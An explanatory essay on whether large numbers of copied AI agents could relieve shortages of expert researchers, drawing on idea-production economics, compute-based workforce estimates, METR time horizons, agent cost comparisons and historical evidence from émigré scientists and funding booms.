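# Whether AI agents can relax labour constraints on scientific and industrial progress

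## The argument that copied AI workers could replace scarce experts

Progress in science and industry depends partly on people who take a long time to train. A chip designer or a protein chemist may spend ten years in education before adding anything new to the field, so the number of such experts cannot be doubled quickly. By contrast, whoever holds a trained AI model can run many copies of it at once. Some technologists and economists have therefore asked whether AI agents (AI systems that use tools such as code and search to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) could do the work of the missing experts, and how much that would speed up research and production. The answer depends first on what the missing experts would have contributed.

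### What one more taxonomist would add

Taxonomy, the branch of biology that names and classifies species, has a large backlog and few people to clear it. The World Register of Marine Species lists about 250,000 species and, according to Dialogue Earth's *Haul of 1,100 new ocean species in one year* (2026), has gained a little over 2,000 new entries a year over the last decade. Estimates of the true number of marine species go as high as about 2.2 million, and at that pace adding the rest would take roughly nine centuries. In 48% of the 89 countries that one survey covered, fewer than ten people work on plant taxonomy. Biologists call the lack of such expertise, together with the gaps in the classification, the "taxonomic impediment".

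Museums already hold many specimens of species that no one has described. *New species and new records of families, genera and species* (2025), a paper on the land snails of French Guiana, cites a sample of 600 species that taxonomists described in 2007, on average 21 years after their discovery. No professional taxonomist co-wrote the snail paper.

One more expert could apparently describe many more species. *Turbo taxonomy approaches*, a paper on quick methods for describing parasitoid wasps, estimates that a practitioner needs about 15 hours per species and could describe roughly 100 new species in a full-time year. In 2026, Ocean Census, a project to catalogue marine life, brought together specialists in Germany who described more than 200 species of isopods (the crustaceans that include woodlice) in two weeks.

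For the argument about AI, a field has a labour constraint when adding qualified workers, with all else fixed, would noticeably raise progress. The definition concerns the next worker, who may contribute much less than the average one. Plant taxonomy is an awkward case. A botanist writing for the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh counted the people who had published plant names in each decade since 1753 and found about ten thousand working today, more than ever before. But the number of names they publish each year has stayed flat for half a century, and the number per author has been falling for 130 years.

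Much else changed while the number of plant taxonomists grew, so those figures don't establish that the latest few thousand added almost nothing. Journals now expect a proper analysis where two lines were once enough, and the easy species have already been described. The botanist also wonders whether more of the names now come from graduate students who publish a few and then change careers, though this would be hard to test. *Progress in the discovery of isopods* (2023) records a similar fall in species per taxonomist and gives two rival explanations, that most species already have names or that each description now takes far more work. By contrast, a regression in *Protecting hidden treasures* (2025), a study of flowering plants in Brazil, attributes half or more of the variation in species descriptions to the number of active taxonomists, though a rise in funding or public interest could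 increase both. The definition requires holding everything else fixed, and neither the author counts nor the regression does that.

The main constraint also varies within the field. A lack of people who can identify specimens is plausibly why a jar's contents are still unidentified after 21 years on a shelf. Sampling unexplored sea floor requires a ship, which many of the countries with the richest waters do not have.

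### Why experts are scarce

The economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) bases a theory of innovation on a difference between physical assets and knowledge. A government can buy a ship and use it the day it arrives, but it cannot buy a taxonomist's knowledge and install it in somebody else. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, so the burden of knowledge grows for each generation as the frontier moves further away. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves them fewer years in which to invent, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them dependent on colleagues.

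Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

Jones examined the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999, and found the birth dates of some 55,000 inventors through a public-records website. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew by 35%, from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technology categories. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next. Jones acknowledges that the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, and the age figure covers only people who first patented between 25 and 35. Still, the findings together would be hard to explain if the frontier of knowledge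 had stood still, because inventors who studied longer should then have become broader rather than narrower.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this explanation. It argues that something in research is getting harder, but that the cause may be different, such as scientific institutions wasting the extra resources they receive.

Jones saw a few possible solutions. A scientific revolution might simplify a field so that newcomers have less to learn, or schools might pass on knowledge faster, although he expected human physiology to limit that. He did not consider copying a trained model in 2009. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, so a copy of those weights has the same knowledge without further training. Jones (2025) later suggested in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's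 ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may let it overcome the limits of individual human researchers.

### Researchers, ideas and Moore's law

Economists describe the link between researchers and progress with an idea production function, an equation that takes research inputs and existing knowledge and returns the rate of new discovery. In its simplest useful form it reads:

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

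Here A is the level of knowledge or technology in the field, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and "growth" is its percentage increase per year. S is the number of researchers. The constant α (alpha) covers everything else that affects research productivity, from equipment to institutions. The exponent λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, determines how much adding researchers raises growth. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers get in each other's way or chase the same discoveries and λ is only 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by about 41%. The exponent β (beta), the difficulty parameter, determines how quickly progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0.5, growth is half as fast once A has quadrupled, with the same number of researchers.

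Setting λ to 1 and β to 0 gives Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. If β is above zero, progress in a field slows when its workforce stops growing. Holding the growth rate steady requires S^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so the number of researchers has to keep growing. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of S.

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, across industries, products and firms. Nearly everywhere, research effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. The paper's leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining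 it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Those numbers give a rough estimate of β. If transistor density doubles every two years for forty years, it doubles twenty times, a roughly million-fold improvement. If an 18-fold rise in researchers was just enough to keep that pace, and λ is 1, then β for chips is about 0.2, which means each doubling required about 15% more researchers than the one before.

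Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so a laboratory that buys an expensive machine appears in the data as a laboratory with more staff. The 18-fold rise therefore includes equipment, and it does not by itself show how much of the extra effort had to be human thought.

A newer study disputes the general finding. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, summarises it in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and three co-authors followed American firms for more than four decades and found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than they used to and turn ideas into growth about as well as ever. They attribute slower growth to trends common to all firms, whether or not they innovate. The study does not identify these trends, but EIG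 suggests they may include slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth in the supply of labour since the 1970s, and regulation.

Which account is right matters a good deal for AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, the obvious remedy is a larger research workforce, which human populations cannot supply indefinitely. If Fort and her co-authors are right, many more ideas could still leave the economy's main problem unsolved. Even under the first, more hopeful account, the equation implies that a one-time increase in researchers raises growth only temporarily. If λ and β are both 1 and a field multiplies its researchers by 100, its growth rate rises a hundredfold, then falls back to its original level by the time A has also risen a hundredfold. The field still makes that hundredfold advance far sooner than it otherwise would have.

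### Substitutes and complements

The equation has only one explicit input, S, and includes the rest in α. Real research uses several inputs, and the effect of making one abundant depends on how they combine. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. Two equally trained taxonomists are close substitutes, because if one falls ill the other can describe the species. Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other. Taxonomists and specimens are complements, because ten more taxonomists can't describe any species if they have no specimens.

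Most pairs of inputs are neither perfect substitutes nor perfect complements. A good analyst can make up for some missing data, for example, but not all of it. The relation can also change over time, because people find ways around a shortage when they have years to do it. AI agents help most where they are good substitutes for experts and where the things that complement experts are already plentiful or easy to get.

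### The copying argument, step by step

The best-known statement of the case for abundance is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has a commercial interest in the argument. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and could work unsupervised on tasks lasting days or weeks. It would have no body, but could control existing laboratory equipment and robots.

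The computing power that a company uses to train the model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each a separate running session. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or as a team. Amodei summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asked readers to picture 50 million such people. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought systems of this kind could arrive within one to two years.

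Spelled out for a particular field, the argument that copies could lift its labour constraint needs five premises:

1. Progress in the field depends on expert labour, so that more of it, with all else fixed, would bring noticeably more progress.
2. AI agents can do that labour, including the parts of an expert's job that nobody writes down.
3. Copies are cheap and plentiful enough to outnumber the experts the field has now.
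4. The other inputs, such as experiments, data, machines, materials and permits, do not bind once labour is abundant.
5. People and firms put the results to use.

If all five premises hold, the field can progress faster by running more agents. In the equation, the first premise means that λ is well above zero, the second that a copy counts towards S, and the third that S can become very large. The fourth means that the rest of the research process, which the equation includes in α, can keep up with a much bigger workforce. The equation does not cover the fifth, because A can rise through journal publications without anything changing in a factory or a hospital.

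The premises can also hold in part, so it is usually more useful to ask how far each one holds, and in which fields. Agents that do half of an expert's work still give the expert more time for the other half. A field where equipment becomes the limit at ten times today's labour could still use more labour up to that point.

Amodei accepts the fourth premise only within limits. In his essay, he rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists call the gain from one more unit of labour or capital its marginal return. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

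Amodei's list of factors that could limit what intelligence achieves includes the speed of cells and machines, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit progress severely at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for example through laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. He still predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Jones has since turned Amodei's question into a formal model.

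Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, dispute an earlier step in the argument. They doubt that the second premise will hold over the next ten years or so, because they expect scientists to keep an advantage in judgment, especially where data are sparse. They define judgment as the ability to discern the practical and normative meaning of actual and possible states of the world. On their account, AI makes scientists more productive but does not replace them, so the number of trained people would still limit how fast science can go.

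## How many agents can run, and what each is worth in expert labour

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips, memory and electricity. The available hardware therefore largely determines whether copies can outnumber a field's experts. How much the number of copies matters depends on how much expert work each one does and what that work costs.

### From chips to working hours

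A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, so tokens per second are a convenient measure of a stock of chips' capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates this capacity for the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025, which supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. On short requests, they could write 20 billion tokens per second. If the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the figure drops to 500 million. The lower figure suits agents better, because they reread long records of code, search results and their own earlier steps.

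Getting from there to a workforce takes five steps:

1. Suppose that 44% of the chips run models, while the rest train new ones or test research ideas. That was OpenAI's share in an earlier Epoch estimate. It leaves 220 million tokens per second.
2. Let each agent write 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch thought users would accept. About 6.3 million agents can then run at once.
3. Agents can work 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person with an eight-hour day.
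4. Suppose an agent needs 300,000 tokens for an hour's worth of expert work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put the figure for the model GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million on software tasks. At 35 tokens per second, the agent takes about 2.4 hours, so it works at 0.42 times a person's speed.
5. Multiplying 6.3 million by 3 and by 0.42 gives the labour of about 8 million full-time workers.

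This counts only tasks that the model can do, and it ignores failures. A tenfold change in most of the assumptions carries straight through to the answer:

| Change | Agents running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 million | 8 million |
| Ten times as many chips | 63 million | 80 million |
| Ten times as many tokens per hour of expert work | 6.3 million | 0.8 million |
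| Each agent ten times as fast, total tokens unchanged | 0.63 million | 8 million |

The agents already work around the clock, so their hours per day cannot rise. The amount of material they reread matters about as much as the number of chips. If they reread 25,000 tokens instead of 128,000, the same hardware would supply about 95 million workers.

### More agents or faster agents

In the last row of the table, speeding up each agent doesn't reduce total labour, but on real chips it does. To produce the next token, a rack of chips must read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. One read serves every agent whose next token the rack is computing, so a full rack produces many more tokens per read than a nearly empty one.

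Under Epoch's simplified formula for short requests, before its corrections for real-world losses, a rack of 72 chips with 870 users gives each of them about 770 tokens per second. Cutting the number of users to 87 raises each user's speed by only 43%, to about 1,100 tokens per second, and reduces the rack's total output to a seventh. Beyond 870 users, total output stops rising and each user's speed falls. With 25,000 tokens of material per request, total output stops rising at about 130 users.

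Running fewer, faster agents can still be worthwhile when work has to be done in sequence. In debugging a complex system, for example, each fix reveals the next problem, and extra agents can't start on a problem that nobody has found yet. A thousand slow agents are better suited to a thousand separate one-hour problems, provided that the copies don't all make the same attempt.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. The agents in the example above were slower than people. An agent that uses 300,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and finishes in 20 minutes, must write 250 tokens per second. The chips in the example could run fewer than a million agents at that speed.

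An agent's output also depends on the tools it uses. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much as people on code and documents, the same range that Amodei gave for his "country of geniuses". On desktop software, with its menus and loading times, it estimates that agents are as fast as people or slower. They need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on that software.

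### Other estimates of the AI workforce

Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI alone had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting machine output into human work. Three methods applied to the same chips give estimates that differ by up to a factor of 800. The first two start from Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each token is equivalent to a token of human thought, and people think at 380 words per minute, that output equals the work of 80 million people. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens to do a person's work as it used on METR's software tasks, the output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. The third method divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and gives about 100,000 workers.

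*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, starts from processor time instead and estimates that half an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip replaces one expert hour on tasks that models can already solve. The world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran models, they would supply 8 million expert-hours every hour, or the work of 24 million people on eight-hour days. 01.me estimates 6.8 million digital employees worldwide, before allowing for their speed. This is close to Epoch's 7 million and the 8 million in the worked example mostly by coincidence, since one figure covers a single company and the others cover much more.

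Eight million agents would be few compared with the world's knowledge workers, but many compared with some specialised groups. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, points out that a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. Eight million is under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. But the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people in total, by Epoch's count, and about as many botanists publish plant names. Agents running on a small share of the world's chips could outnumber either group, though that would help only if they could do the work.

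Epoch also expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold each year, which would turn 8 million workers into more than 300 million in three years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, and they base much of their argument on this difference.

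### How long a task an agent can finish

Running more copies of an agent doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects on these grounds to the usual idea production function, which adds up researchers as interchangeable units. The function implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same applies to many copies of a weak model compared with one strong researcher.

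METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of what a single copy can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may take much less than eight hours to finish a task that takes a professional eight hours.

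In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR's first paper had found a doubling every seven months, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

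The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

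A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. A project of five such tasks in a row succeeds about 3% of the time if nobody corrects the failures, compared with 59% if the success rate per task is 90%. The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks the agent could do reliably would get far more from it than the 50% rate suggests.

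METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come with full instructions, most are scored automatically, and the people who set the human times start without knowing the project, as a new hire would. An expert who knows the project would often need less time, so a horizon of 27 hours means less than 27 hours of that expert's work. The newest report includes some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found its clearest speed-ups in programming and mathematics,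 where developers can check answers automatically and train on the result.

### What an agent-hour replaces

Records from inside AI companies come closer to ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often OpenAI estimated that its agents finished tasks delegated by its own researchers without anyone stepping in. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task rather than better models.

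So agents here succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two hours, far short of 27. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% success and finds that, for the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The gap may exaggerate the agents' weakness, since some tasks researchers hand over could be impossible for anybody, an objection Naam discusses. Still, an agent that replaces an expert has to do the work in the expert's conditions, and company records seem the better guide to whether it can.

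The average also hides large differences within one occupation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models.

An agent-workday is worth roughly an eighth of a researcher's workday, based on one usage figure and one survey. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. At those rates, a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, and the remaining six would run about 34 agent-workdays every day. These would replace the four people, at about 8.5 agent-workdays per person. The survey question was hypothetical and respondents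 had never seen the trade carried out, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but it would have to be too low by a factor of eight for an agent-hour to equal an expert-hour.

### When an agent is cheaper than an expert

A low exchange rate need not matter if agents are cheap enough. For a single task, the test is whether the agent delivers more successful work per dollar than a person. Let c be the cost of one attempt, k the cost of checking it, p the chance that it succeeds, and W what a person would charge for the whole task. If failures are visible and each retry has the same chance of success, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average. It is the cheaper choice when

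(c + k) / p < W

Trying the agent once and giving the job to a person if it fails leads to the same threshold. This policy costs c + k + (1 − p)W on average, which is less than W exactly when c + k is less than pW. It is safer in practice than retrying until the agent succeeds, because an agent that always fails on a task would add c + k with every retry.

If a task takes an engineer three hours at $100 an hour, W is $300. At 300,000 tokens per expert-hour, one attempt by an agent uses 900,000 tokens. Epoch calculated in May 2026 that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or $60 per million, so the attempt costs $54. If the engineer then needs half an hour to check the result, that adds $50, for a total of $104 per attempt. With OpenAI's success rate of 46%, the expected cost is $104 divided by 0.46, or $226, which is less than the $300 for the engineer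 to do the task.

The agent's cost advantage is smaller than it seems. Epoch puts a software engineer's hourly rate at $50 to $100, and at $50 the person costs $150 while the agent costs $172. If checking takes an hour instead of half an hour, the agent is also more expensive at $100. With a free automatic check, the agent's cost drops to $117. The formula leaves out the extra cost of errors that the check misses.

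The test is easier to pass when experts are scarce, because their time costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 3,200 hours of specialist time for timing new METR tasks would cost more than a million dollars, or about $310 an hour. At that rate, the same task costs more than $900 from a person and about $450 from an agent with the same success rate. That success rate is doubtful, since work that only a few specialists can do may well be harder for the model too.

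Actual bills for agents have grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time per day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers. The Rundown AI put the median at $2,400 by October. Dividing that by 5.7 agent-workdays gives a little over $50 per agent-hour, about the wage of a cheaper engineer. (The division mixes a median with an average, and a few heavy users probably make the true figure higher.) Agents at that price save money only because they do some tasks much faster than people. They also still take up human time. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

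### When demand outruns the chips

If agents pass the cost test on many tasks, users will want more of them than the available chips can run. Epoch estimated demand in early 2026 at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 500 million to 20 billion, so supply may still have exceeded demand. But demand was growing roughly tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and at those rates even a tenfold surplus would disappear in about two years. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use within the company's research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

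A shortage raises the price of running a model, which can change whether an agent passes the cost test. In the three-hour example, the agent is cheaper than the $100 engineer only while an attempt costs less than $88, so a price rise of about 60% would make the engineer cheaper. Agents then go to whoever will pay the most. A software company that earns millions from a faster product can outbid a museum that has unnamed snails and too few taxonomists, so the museum's work would be limited by money instead of staff.

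Better software can counter a chip shortage by getting more work from each chip. Epoch expects ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper models if computing power runs short, and expects those models to match today's best soon. It is hard to predict how much labour a fixed stock of chips could supply in a few years because published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, as Tadepalli notes.

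Adding more chips requires more power stations and more investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged in 2025 that computing power could keep growing on trend until 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy and a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons growth might fall below trend. Energy forecasts may also be too low. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, argues that they may leave out the electricity needed to run very large numbers of agents. Replacing a large part of the expert workforce would require running agents in such numbers.

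## What happened when fields gained more human researchers

Running millions of agents would suddenly and greatly increase the supply of research labour. The supply of human researchers has never grown on that scale, but smaller increases are the closest test of whether a lack of labour limits progress in a field. National trends are a poor test. EIG notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged, but too much else changed in that period to isolate the effect of adding inventors. Better evidence comes from researchers who moved for reasons unrelated to the state of their field, because a government had driven them out or had collapsed.

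### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

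The study covers 166 classes of US patents in which at least one of the 535 chemists had patented. Sixty classes contained a patent by an émigré, and the other 106 served as a comparison. Moser and colleagues counted patents by American inventors before and after the dismissals, leaving out the émigrés' own. The yearly number of patents per class rose from 149 to 287 in the émigré classes and from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After controlling for other influences, such as the age of each technology, they estimated a gain of 75 patents per class per year, or 31%.

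Moser and colleagues tested whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to boom. They looked at where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with its American future in mind. This method gave an even larger increase of 71%. The evidence is weakest when the analysis accounts for each class's earlier trend, because many of the yearly effects are then statistically insignificant.

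The gain came from inventors new to the émigré fields. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors, who had worked in those fields before 1933, contributed nothing to the gain and became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent.

These results support a labour constraint, but the professors' own labour can't explain how large the effect was. Seventy-five extra patents in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, while the émigrés obtained roughly ten a year at their peak. The 4,500 includes some double counting because many patents belong to several classes, but the gap is still very large. The professors were probably the visible part of a larger migration, which included at least 34 younger chemists, and they passed on what they knew. American chemistry seems to have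 lacked their knowledge at least as much as their working hours. That knowledge also spread slowly. The difference between the two groups of classes was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were close to retirement.

### Mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

American mathematics had a similar influx sixty years later, with a very different result. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They had published an average of 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 7 for American mathematicians.

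Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation and had different strengths from American mathematics. Soviet researchers published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose subjects overlapped with Soviet work to those whose subjects did not.

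American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with those of Soviet mathematicians published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American mathematician published 6.8. The quarter with the most overlap also published about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. Some mathematicians stopped publishing altogether, and this effect was by far the strongest among those in the first ten years of their careers.

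The émigrés' arrival did not measurably increase the total output of American mathematics. Based on their earlier records, the Americans were expected to publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published 8,875. The émigrés added 371, bringing the total to about 9,245, and the remaining shortfall is within the margin of error. Over the longer period to 2008, the estimated gain is 284 papers a year, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

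The most likely reason is that the number of research jobs barely changed. Mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, but all of them refused.

On a strict definition, which holds everything else fixed, this is evidence against a labour constraint in American mathematics in the 1990s, because there were fewer posts than people to fill them. This applies only partly to AI agents, because they need no salary or professorship. But agents would compete for journal space and readers, and Borjas and Doran find that competition for publication also caused some of the harm.

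A count of papers also misses part of what the émigrés brought. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems.

### When governments paid for more research

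Governments usually try to expand research by spending more on it, hoping to attract more researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is salaries, and that higher pay only slightly increases the number of scientists. Much of the extra money therefore raises the wages of scientists who already have jobs. In American wage data, government research spending raised pay most for specialists in defence-related subjects, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on the study.

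Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high. At the upper end, a programme that appeared to produce 150 extra units of research might have produced only 100. Private firms also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research of their own.

Goolsbee's finding that wages rise while research grows more slowly than spending supports a labour constraint, because it is what we would expect if people, rather than money, were in short supply. It also raises the question in the title of Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001). Agents could make the supply of research labour much more responsive to funding, but if chips were short, the extra money would raise the price of computing instead of wages.

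A larger test began in 1998, when the United States set out to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003, an increase of 76% after inflation. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found little clear evidence that output rose with spending. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles. They caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that paper counts are a poor measure of quality.

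The money attracted people, but mostly into junior positions. The number of postdocs (recent PhD graduates on temporary research contracts) rose rapidly, while the number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, the success rate for grant applications from previously funded scientists fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006. Many of the young researchers who trained during the boom could not find positions to move into.

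Giving each scientist a team of agents could have a similar effect, adding many assistants but no more people to choose the questions. Freeman and Van Reenen blame part of the disappointing result on the speed of the increase, because disruption grows faster than the number of people a laboratory takes on. If it grows with the square of that number, hiring 100 people at once causes 10,000 units of disruption, while hiring 20 a year for five years causes 2,000. Agents would be easier to absorb because they need no recruitment or years of training, and nobody's career suffers when a laboratory stops using them, but the laboratory would still have to reorganise its work around them.

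### Crowding in large fields

Researchers also have limited time to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers across 241 subjects and compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25 in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that publish 100,000, so the rankings change much less in larger fields.

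Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers and referees judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which disadvantages unfamiliar ideas. When many new ideas arrive together, they also compete for attention, so few get enough to spread through the field.

The study also measures how disruptive each paper is. A paper scores highly if later authors cite it without citing the older work it drew on. As fields grow, a smaller share of their papers rank among the most disruptive 5%, but there are also more papers. Multiplying the two gives the number of highly disruptive papers per year:

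| Papers in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

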